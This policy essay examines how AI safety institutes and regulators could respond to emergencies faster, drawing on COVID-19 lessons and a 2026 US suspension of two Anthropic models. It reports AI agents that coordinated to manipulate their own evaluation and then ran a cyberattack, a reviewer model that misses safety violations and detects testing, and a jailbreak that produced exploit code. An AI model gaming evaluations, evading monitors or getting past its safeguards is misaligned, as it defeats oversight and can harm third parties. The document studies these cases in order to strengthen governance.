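# Preparing AI safety institutes and regulators to act at crisis speed

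## What AI safety institutes and regulators can and cannot do in an emergency

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise ministers on the risks. Britain founded its own, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with something similar. Most of these institutes cannot give orders, whereas regulators have legal powers, and a company that ignores them risks a fine or the loss of its market. Governments designed both for work that takes months, such as testing a model before release or reviewing a company's paperwork, but an AI emergency might leave officials only days or hours. During COVID-19, some governments did in weeks what normally took them years, and anyone designing an AI body has to ask which of the arrangements they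 used could be set up in advance. The five main candidates are a legal power to halt a deployment, access agreed with developers, reserve staff, emergency money and rehearsed decisions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, illustrates the difference between testing models and giving orders. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of evaluating models and gathering evidence for others to use in governing. The document argued that only a government can run evaluations that touch national security, since these require very sensitive knowledge. The institute has since become good at evaluating models. When it tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, it found continued improvement on short puzzle-like challenges and a significant jump on simulated attacks with many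 steps. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency that helps British organisations defend their networks.

However, if such a test showed a model to be dangerous and the developer disagreed, AISI could tell the company, tell ministers and publish, but it could not make anyone act. In November, Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stated in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ. The committee lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

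Even the access AISI has to models can be withdrawn. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading US labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. A gap of that length is an irritation for a research programme, but it would last for most of an emergency.

### Who can do what, as of December 2026

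The table compares AISI with five other bodies. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's testing centre and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. In November it was reported under a new name, CAISSI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services, including generative AI. California and New York have each passed a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

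| Body | Test models | Demand information | Order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | Yes, under voluntary agreements | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, and the Commission can require access | Yes, with fines for refusal | Yes, through the Commission, which can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes; many public services need a security assessment before launch | Yes | Yes, it can suspend a service that breaks the rules |
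| California Office of Emergency Services | No | Receives the incident reports and risk summaries that developers must file | No; the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties |
| New York Department of Financial Services | No | Will receive developers' reports from January 2027 | No; the state's Attorney General will be able to sue for penalties |

The two bodies with the longest record of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities are the ones with no power to compel, and only two of the six can stop anything. The European power is also new, since the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

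Both halt powers apply mainly to products on the market, so they do little about models that have not been released. *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on the German blog ai-monitor, makes this point about Europe, noting that labs now use their strongest models internally for months, largely to build the next ones, before any outside body sees them, and that some models never reach the public. China's rules for generative AI likewise exempt organisations that do not serve the public. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted weak controls on internal use among its ten gaps. It also noted that Britain's reach is limited because American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models. A British halt order might bind a company's British customers without stopping the company from running the system abroad, for example in Virginia.

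None of the laws the table is based on creates an emergency fund for AI. An official who needed to hire a security firm or rent a large amount of computing power overnight would have to use an ordinary budget or ask a finance ministry for money.

A government has powers beyond those of its AI safety institute or regulator. The UK has no AI-specific law, as the House of Lords Library notes, and handles AI through the existing legal frameworks for each area in which it is used. Some of these are broad. For example, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations. Parliament did not write the Act with AI models in mind, so officials should work out how it applies to them before an emergency.

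### Three kinds of emergency

The most likely emergency is probably the misuse of a model to mount a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has described hostile actors' interest in both. AISI tracks the length of hacking task an AI can complete by itself, measured by how long the task would take a person. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports AISI's finding that this length had been doubling every eight months, that the doubling time had dropped below five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then are improving even faster.

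A quantity that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every five months grows about 5.3-fold. If officials drafted a danger threshold today and brought it into force 18 months later, the quantity would have grown about twelvefold in the meantime at the faster rate. The trend comes from test tasks and may slow, but ordinary rule-making would struggle to keep up even if it slowed considerably.

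AI-assisted cyberattacks are also rising. The NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Better reporting could explain some of the increase, but hardly all of it. One attack that month took services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, cited evidence that AI had assisted the attack.

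A biological attack carried out with an AI model's help might go unnoticed until people fall ill. Halting the model at that point could keep the next attacker from using it but would do nothing for the patients. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download, a halt might not stop the next attacker either, because nobody can recall the copies.

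Loss of control is the emergency that people find hardest to take seriously, and until this year it was fair to call it hypothetical. The House of Lords Library still describes high uncertainty about how likely such incidents are, what form they would take and when they would happen. But there is now at least one real case. According to ai-monitor's summary of AISI's account, in July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) coordinated over five days to manipulate their own evaluation, though they were supposed to be working in isolation from one another. About 700 of them then carried out a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI learned of it when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

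For anyone planning a response, the most important detail is that the victim raised the alarm, even though the developer had every log and every incentive to look. One reason to expect more such cases is the volume of agent activity. ai-monitor reports that around 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring has flagged about 100,000 of their transcripts, and people have read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

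Using another AI to read the transcripts helps less than one would hope. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. As a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when AISI also showed it the written reasoning of the model under review. In 85% of runs it suspected it was being tested, which makes it hard to infer from a system's good behaviour in a test that it behaves well elsewhere. An official trying to establish whether an incident is real, or whether it is over, would be relying on tools with these error rates.

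The remaining kind of emergency is a fault in a model or supplier that many organisations depend on, which affects all of them at once. It can happen without an attacker or a misbehaving agent. The best-known precedent did not involve AI. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed, on Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but hospitals and airlines spent days restoring their machines, many of them by hand. The fault was immediately apparent and the decision was easy, so nearly all the delay was in carrying out the repair.

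If hospitals, banks and benefit offices run on a model with a fault of this sort, the usual remedy of shutting it down would itself cause an outage. Officials would need to know who depends on the model before they could judge whether to stop it, and no government body currently has an obvious place to look that up.

### What the UK government has said it will do

On 12 October 2026, the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI and the NCSC were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It conceded that a major incident could unfold "quicker and wider" than those governments are designed to handle, and that responding would take expertise and capabilities that do not yet exist.

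Most of the rest was a list of things to look into. The government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to better protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including loss of control. It would also examine how organisations could identify and report near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). It still had to settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to report them. The firmest commitment was to extend two defensive pilots, which had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems.

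In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate wherever necessary and told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The advice is sound, but he has no power to forbid such a release.

Seven weeks later, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read parts of it aloud to a parliamentary committee the day after they dated it. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth* and was questioning Burnham, published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could come to build better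 AI with no human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They concluded, also with hedging, that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had come a lot closer in recent months. Press reports attributed that remark to the letter, but the transcript shows it was Burnham's own.

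The directors told Burnham, as Faisal quotes them, that no known method ensures a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that AI systems could take over more of AI development while the ability to monitor them weakens. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the line that there is "no reliable evidence" today's safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If that is right, prevention will sometimes fail, and the speed of the response matters more than governments have assumed. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter's date, adds that faster development could outrun efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. An institute would then know less about the model involved in an emergency than it would today.

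Burnham answered with four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the labs, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Governments should steer AI towards public benefit and keep powerful models out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. At home he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which settles who would meet in an emergency.

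### Response time as a sum

"Faster" is a vague aim, and it helps to break it up. Response time runs from the start of an emergency to effective action, and it has four parts:

Response time = detection + verification + decision + execution

Detection lasts from the start of an incident until someone who could respond hears of it. Verification lasts until officials know enough about what is happening and which system is responsible to justify acting. Decision ends when a person with authority gives an instruction. Execution ends when the instruction has taken effect, for example when the model is offline, the agents have stopped or a hospital's machines are running again.

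The delays in the cases above belong to different stages of the response. In the Hugging Face attack, detection alone took five days or more, counting from when the agents began to coordinate. The 17 days without model access would have delayed verification. The CrowdStrike failure was nearly all in execution. Where a body has no power to halt anything, the decision stage lasts as long as it takes to persuade the company or pass a law.

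A hypothetical incident shows why it helps to break response time into stages. Suppose detection takes 120 hours, verification 48, decision 24 and execution 8, for a total of 200 hours. A new legal power that cuts the decision from 24 hours to 2 saves 22 hours, or 11% of the total. A reporting duty that cuts detection from 120 hours to 24 saves 96 hours, or 48%. A government that creates a halt power without improving detection would therefore save little time. Once the reporting duty has cut the total to 104 hours, the same legal power saves 21%, because shortening one stage makes the others a larger share of the total.

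The five arrangements shorten these stages. Authority, meaning a legal power that already exists, shortens the time needed to decide, because nobody has to find a legal basis or wait for Parliament. It also shortens the time needed to carry out the decision, because a company that receives a binding order has less to negotiate about. Access includes a duty to report incidents and near misses, which brings detection forward, and agreed terms for examining models and logs and interviewing staff, which let verification begin the same day.

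Reserve staff mostly speed up verification, which is skilled work that a small institute cannot do around the clock for long. Some would also be needed during execution, to help organisations hit by an incident or a shutdown. Money for computing power and outside specialists shortens the same two stages. Rehearsal most directly shortens the decision stage, because officials will already have debated who may act on what evidence. It should also reduce unintended delays in the hand-overs between stages.

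The sum overstates the total time where stages can overlap. In a well-prepared body, lawyers would draft an order while testers were still confirming the facts. The quickest way to shorten verification is to act on weaker evidence, but a government that does so will sometimes shut down a harmless system. How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistaken halt would do and how easily officials could reverse it. They could reasonably act on a strong suspicion to halt a chatbot that writes marketing copy, but they would want much stronger evidence before halting a model that runs hospital admissions.

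## What made governments fast or slow in COVID-19, and which lessons carry over to AI

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020. Both had an emergency procedure for approving medical products on less evidence than usual, and both used it to approve their first test on 4 February. The Japan Times (2020) reported that South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people by mid-March. Laboratories in the United States, which has more than six times the population, had run about 60,000 tests by then, roughly one-thirtieth as many per head.

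### One legal instrument, two results

South Korea created its emergency authorisation for test kits after it was slow to expand testing in a 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a severe lung infection. A traveller brought the infection home, and the outbreak grew to 186 cases. Park, Kim and Lee (2025), who work for the country's disease control agency, report in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* that the agency at first ran every test itself. It added 17 local government laboratories on 30 May, five commercial ones on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, when new cases were already falling. No company had an approved test kit, so hospitals had to work out which research-grade products they could trust. After the outbreak, the government also set up a standing forum with private experts. Lee (2020) reports in *Steering the Private Sector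 in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* that the government raised its infectious disease budget from $58 million to $135 million in 2016.

On 27 January 2020, with four known cases in South Korea, officials called more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and promised quick approval for test kits. They invited applications the next day, and the day after that they published their own testing method for companies to work from. A kit had to perform at least as well as the officials' test. Three days after the first approval, 47 private medical institutions had passed training and proficiency checks and begun testing, which raised national capacity from 2,000 tests a day to 20,000. South Korea had this capacity by 18 February, when officials found the first case in a large outbreak at a church in Daegu.

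The American procedure had a different effect because hospitals and universities in the United States could ordinarily develop tests and use them in their own laboratories with little federal review. Once the health secretary declared an emergency, those laboratories needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products. The declaration helped manufacturers, who would otherwise have needed full approval, but it hindered the laboratories. *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* also concludes that the requirement slowed the tests that are usually available first. Private hospitals in South Korea already needed approved kits, so the emergency procedure could only give them more freedom.

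This would have mattered less if the one authorised American test had worked. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had made it, and 26 public health laboratories had reported trouble with one of its components by 12 February. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, found in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) that the federal government had no plan to fill the gap if the CDC's test failed.

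The laboratory that led work on the kit had two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) adds that the laboratory had no written procedures for making a test kit and sent kits out before it had finished checking them. To save time, the CDC had a single facility make both the test's ingredients and the viral material for checking them, which it normally avoided because one could contaminate the other. An FDA official who visited the CDC concluded that contamination during manufacturing caused the kit's failure, though the CDC's own analysis was inconclusive.

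The FDA was also slow to learn how few laboratories were able to test. It dealt with test developers and had no regular contact with the laboratories using the tests, so it assumed that dozens were up and running. On 21 February, after seeing press reports, it asked the CDC and learned that there were seven. Fortune (2020) put the number of laboratories able to test at 12 until late that month. According to a further review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, a task force linking the agencies that oversee laboratory testing had existed since February 2019, and COVID-19 was its first emergency.

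On 29 February the FDA relented and let qualified laboratories start testing once they had checked their own test and notified the agency. They had 15 working days to apply for authorisation. Seven did so within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. In the response-time sum, the FDA's decision on the CDC's test took one day. Nearly all the delay came afterwards, from faulty execution that took more than two weeks to fix and from the time the FDA took to notice how far testing had fallen short.

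Loosening the rules let some bad tests reach the market. On 16 March the FDA allowed developers to sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without any authorisation. On 4 May, after bad tests had appeared, it tightened the policy for commercial manufacturers. South Korea had approved its kits after a brief review and then checked laboratories' results against the government's own on an initial pool of patient samples, which caught errors without holding everyone up at the start.

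The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because South Korea had its own test-kit industry. Park and colleagues acknowledge that relying on imports would have taken substantially longer. South Korea had also used its emergency procedure before, during the 2016 spread of Zika, when authorising kits and getting private laboratories working took about 60 days. The same steps took 10 days in 2020. The COVID-19 test used the same chemistry as the Zika test, so officials could reuse most of the paperwork and methods. Park and colleagues warn that the process might take longer for a completely new kind of pathogen.

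### A drug trial in nine days

Britain was slow at testing in early 2020 but unusually fast at finding out which drugs worked. RECOVERY, a trial that the University of Oxford ran in British hospitals, compared several existing drugs with ordinary care. The team took nine days to set it up after it was designated an urgent public health study, and recruited 10,000 patients in two months. More than 1,000 people joined in the first 15 days, according to Daily Excelsior's *The inside story of Recovery*.

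Research nurses already worked in hospitals across the National Health Service (NHS), and those hospitals knew from the urgent designation which study to put first. Nobody could have hired and trained a research workforce in nine days. Regulators and ethics committees shortened their reviews. The drugs were already in use for other conditions, so doctors knew their main side effects. The organisers also kept the forms short enough for staff on a crowded ward to complete.

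On 16 June the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had cut deaths within 28 days from 25.7% of patients to 22.9% (The Clinical Times reports the same figures). This meant one life saved for about every 36 patients treated. A trial would need about 3,700 patients in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. No single hospital could enrol nearly that many, but Britain had 176 hospitals following the same protocol.

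The NHS added dexamethasone to its treatment recommendations within four hours of the announcement. It had also built a process to take other drugs from trial results to patients, sometimes within days, according to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Dexamethasone had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021, according to the inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* (April 2026).

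Another trial, REMAP-CAP, shows how much advance planning can help. Its organisers had designed it with a pandemic in mind, though they still had to define the new disease, change the main outcome so that results came sooner, and rewrite the analysis schedule, according to another witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. They made the first amendment on 31 January, the day Britain confirmed its first cases. RECOVERY had no such plan in January but still moved quickly because the hospitals, nurses and reviewers were already in place.

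### Paying for vaccines before anyone knew they worked

A new vaccine normally takes 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, before any other European country. It had given the job of finding and buying vaccines to a Vaccine Taskforce, a temporary unit inside the business department, and had put a venture capitalist, Kate Bingham, in charge. She reported to the Prime Minister, who had given her a clear mandate to move fast.

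Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she had warned the Prime Minister the chances of success were small, and that the government would have to invest before it knew whether any vaccine was safe and effective. Her team formed within weeks and sorted through about 200 candidates. They chose vaccines of different types so that a single flaw could not make them all fail, according to a colleague's statement to the Inquiry.

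Variety mattered because it raised the chance that at least one vaccine would work. Suppose a government backs seven vaccines, each with a 20% chance of working. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. If all seven rest on the same untested idea, so that they all work or all fail, the chance is still 20%, even though the government has paid for all seven.

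Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, had a similar design on a larger scale. The White House announced it in May 2020 and set a target of 300 million doses by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led the science, and an army general, Gustave Perna, ran the logistics. They backed six vaccines of three types and paid for factories to start production while the trials were running. The programme missed its target by a wide margin, but Americans began receiving an authorised vaccine seven months after the launch.

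In both programmes, a few people with the head of government's backing made large decisions, and both programmes accepted losing money on failed vaccines in order to move faster. They were also very lucky and built on decades of earlier research. Hallett lists work on earlier vaccine technologies and existing scientific networks among the reasons for Britain's success, alongside the Taskforce and the willingness to fund vaccines before knowing whether they would work. She wants future pandemic plans to include rapid taskforces and this kind of at-risk funding, and warns against letting the capability decline.

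### February 2020

The same British government had lost most of a month before any of this began. The Inquiry's report on political decisions, published in November 2025, called the response "too little, too late". RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) quotes Hallett describing February 2020 as "a lost month". Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, chaired none of the government's emergency committee meetings that month, and Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) adds that government work slowed over the school half-term holiday.

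Britain locked down on 23 March. Modelling that the Inquiry relied on suggests that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The Inquiry's report also found that voluntary measures before 16 March might have avoided a lockdown altogether, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. The estimate of 23,000 depends on assumptions about behaviour, and people might have complied less a week earlier, when there were fewer deaths in the news. Even so, a seven-day delay is bound to lead to many more deaths when infections are doubling every week or faster.

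Ministers lacked an agreed point at which a worrying situation became one that required action. They already had the legal authority, since they imposed the lockdown under a 1984 public health act that they could have used in February. They also had warning, because the outbreak in China was in the news daily. The Inquiry's first lesson for next time, which East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces, is to plan for several scenarios at once, including long-term ones, so that decision-makers can react quickly.

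### How far to trust these cases

Scores that researchers developed before the pandemic to measure preparedness poorly predicted how countries would fare. The best known is the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. *Why do democracies respond differently to COVID-19?* notes that the index's 2019 edition ranked the United States first of 195 countries and South Korea ninth.

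*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that neither the index nor the Joint External Evaluation, a set of scores from expert assessments of countries' health defences, correlated with how quickly countries detected the virus or how many people died early in the pandemic. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* found the index a similarly poor predictor among rich countries. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* recounts that several studies found higher death rates in better-prepared places.

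That result depends partly on when and how one measures it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom over time. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher index scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, in the expected direction. A correlation of that size accounts for about 30% of the variation in death rates between countries, and the sample was small and limited to one continent.

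Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer also defend the scores in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (2023), objecting that the critical studies mostly used crude totals of cases and deaths up to a fixed date. High-scoring countries tend to be rich, and rich countries have older populations and record more of their deaths, so crude totals make their performance look worse than it was. Ledesma and colleagues, writing in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, adjusted for age and for differences in how fully countries record deaths, and found that higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths. Some of them had helped build the index, so their finding calls for some caution, though this doesn't make the adjustment wrong.

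*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries up to September 2021, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another did have fewer infections. The study estimated that, if trust was the cause, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40%.

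That "if" is a big assumption, because trusting countries differ from distrustful ones in many other ways, including corruption and inequality. The infection figures also came from models. The result is consistent with the Korean evidence, since a country can authorise test kits in a week and still struggle to persuade people to isolate. But it suggests that governments gain less from acting fast when their measures depend on public cooperation.

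For AI bodies, the most useful lesson from the dispute is that the scores recorded whether a country had laboratories, plans and laws. The American failures came from a single supplier, a regulator out of touch with laboratories and a rule that stopped willing people from helping, which a checklist of assets would hardly have revealed. An index of AI preparedness that counted institutes and signed agreements would probably miss similar problems.

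Choosing famous successes also distorts the picture. If every vaccine had failed, as Bingham thought likely, inquiries might now cite the same taskforce and its at-risk spending as an example of waste. Britain's effort on drug treatments outside the big trials got far less attention. One closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called it slower and more bureaucratic than the vaccine programme, and said it had failed people with weak immune systems, whom vaccines could not protect. People who wanted to act early also look better in hindsight. In 2009 several European governments rushed to buy swine flu vaccine and ended up with large surpluses, so a minister who remembered that had some reason to hesitate in February 2020.

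The testing comparison is stronger evidence than the vaccine story because it includes a failure. Two countries used much the same instrument in the same weeks and got opposite results, so one can look for what caused the difference. The vaccine programmes offer little to compare, and it is hard to say whether their success came mainly from outside leadership, money or the underlying science.

### Which of the five arrangements carry over

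*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws on pandemic planning to propose emergency drills, a staffed hotline and inspectors working inside AI companies. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues from several past crises, including COVID-19, that governments in a crisis mostly use arrangements they already have. That is a good reason to set some up for AI in advance, but whether an arrangement that worked in 2020 would work for AI depends on how much its success owed to the circumstances of a pandemic. The table shows whether each arrangement depended on biology, the public's cooperation, a handful of private firms, being easy to reverse, or having weeks to act.

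| Arrangement and its COVID-19 version | Biology | Public cooperation | A few firms | Easy reversal | Weeks to act | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power: emergency authorisation, lockdown law | Partly | For lockdown, heavily | No, many test makers | For authorisation, yes | Yes | Carries over in part |
| Access: shared test methods, news from laboratories | Yes | Little | No, many test makers | Little | Yes | The need carries over, the method does not |
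| Reserve staff: trial network, taskforces | Partly | Yes, patients volunteered | No | Little | For taskforces, yes | Carries over if recruited beforehand |
| Emergency money: vaccines bought at risk | Yes | Yes, people had to accept vaccination | Yes | No | Months | Carries over weakly |
| Rehearsal: earlier use of the same procedure | Partly | No | Partly | No | No, it came beforehand | Carries over, for similar incidents |

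**A legal power to halt a deployment** would need far less public cooperation than a lockdown. Only the company has to obey the order, so the *Lancet* findings on trust matter less here. A halt is also usually easier to reverse, because the developer can switch the model back on, although that would not undo any harm the outage had already done, for example to a hospital. But unlike emergency authorisation, a halt order would forbid people to act, so its closest parallel in 2020 was the lockdown. The British government had the power to impose one and used it late. COVID-19 therefore supports having the law ready, but it does not show that ministers would use it in time.

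Whoever drafts such a power should avoid repeating the mistake of the American testing rule. A prudent-sounding emergency law that barred anyone from examining a suspect model without government clearance would stop the outside researchers who might find the fault first. The drafters should list everyone who could help in an emergency and check that the declaration leaves them at least as free to act as they were before.

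Most differences between COVID-19 and AI make **access** harder for an AI body. Any hospital with a patient had a sample of the virus, whereas the developer may be the only one with the logs that explain what a model did. South Korean officials could choose among more than 20 companies that all wanted approval and sales, but a frontier model usually has one developer, which may lose customers by admitting a fault. Publishing a testing method was safe in January 2020 because the virus could not use the information, while an attacker could use a published account of how officials detect misuse. A friendly meeting at a railway station, like the one in South Korea, will therefore not be enough, and an AI body would need something closer to the terms agreed in advance in vaccine supply contracts. The FDA's ignorance of its own laboratories is still a strong argument for direct contact with the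 people who see failures first, who in AI include customers and victims as well as developers.

The case for **reserve staff** is strong. RECOVERY drew on nurses already working in hospitals, while the CDC's laboratory entered the emergency short of staff and had to plead for more. Neither case depended much on the biology of the virus. The Vaccine Taskforce is a poorer model because it took weeks to assemble. That was quick for a programme lasting months, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in less time. An AI body would need its specialists chosen, cleared and under contract before an emergency. Chatham House suggests forming rapid-response teams from the institutes of allied countries, which already test models together.

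**Emergency money** was decisive for vaccines because development took months and spending could shorten it. Money spent on the third day of an AI incident will not produce a new method for controlling the model, but it can rent computing power, pay a security company and keep a benefits office running by hand. For those purposes, a modest fund that officials can spend within hours would do more than billions that need a minister's approval. At-risk funding makes more sense before an emergency. A government could pay for several different ways of detecting and stopping a misbehaving model, knowing that some will fail. As with the seven vaccines, funding several would raise the chance that at least one works, provided that the methods do not share a weakness.

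**Rehearsal** is the lesson that depends least on the circumstances of a pandemic, and the best evidence for it is South Korea's improvement from 60 days to 10. Part of that improvement came from practice and part from the similarity between the two tests, so an AI body should expect a smaller gain if its next incident looks nothing like its last. South Korean experts had also worked through an imaginary outbreak in December 2019. Shin's *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment* quotes one of them, who credits the exercise with tools the country soon used. But the Zika response had made officials authorise real kits and real laboratories, which a discussion cannot do. The closest equivalent for an AI safety institute would be to use its emergency procedure on small incidents, with a real developer taking part, and to time each stage.

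## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government took a frontier model off the market, although Congress had never given any agency a power specifically for doing so. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Anthropic shut down two models worldwide a little over a day after officials heard of a possible flaw, and the government took another 18 days to let both return.

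### From launch to shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to share frontier models with the government before release. On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5 to a few vetted organisations for defensive security work and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI and private testers had helped probe those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Officials knew the launch date and did not object, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

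Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, but *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government found out only when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models worried him, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

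Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said Anthropic was told in a call at 1 pm Washington time to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. Digital Today, summarising a Politico report, says officials waited about 75 minutes for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take their call. *The Once And Future Fable #2*, from the newsletter thezvi, counters that the White House had waited overnight before trying to reach him.

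At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. By about 10 pm it had taken both models offline.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick did not explicitly order a shutdown, but the licence requirement took effect immediately and carried criminal and civil penalties for violations.

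Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could obey only by switching the models off for Americans too. Screening users at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that customers build models into their own tools, and that foreign staff or contractors may use those tools without logging in to Anthropic's service.

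Lutnick apparently wanted this result. When Amodei told him that the ban meant Anthropic could not keep the model available, Lutnick replied "That's the point", according to a reporter's post on Backlist.

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. One customer, Legion LegalTech, makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the company alleged "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm in court. Anthropic's other models remained available, so most customers could switch to an older one, but some had designed their products around Fable.

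Security teams in allied countries had been using Mythos models to look for weaknesses in critical systems. The order made no exception for them, or for AISI's British staff, whose institute had helped to test Fable. However, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) found that some early testers kept an older preview version, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco. It also reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. That may overstate the loss, because *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* (Leodex, 2026) says the agency was still negotiating and had not obtained working access by early June.

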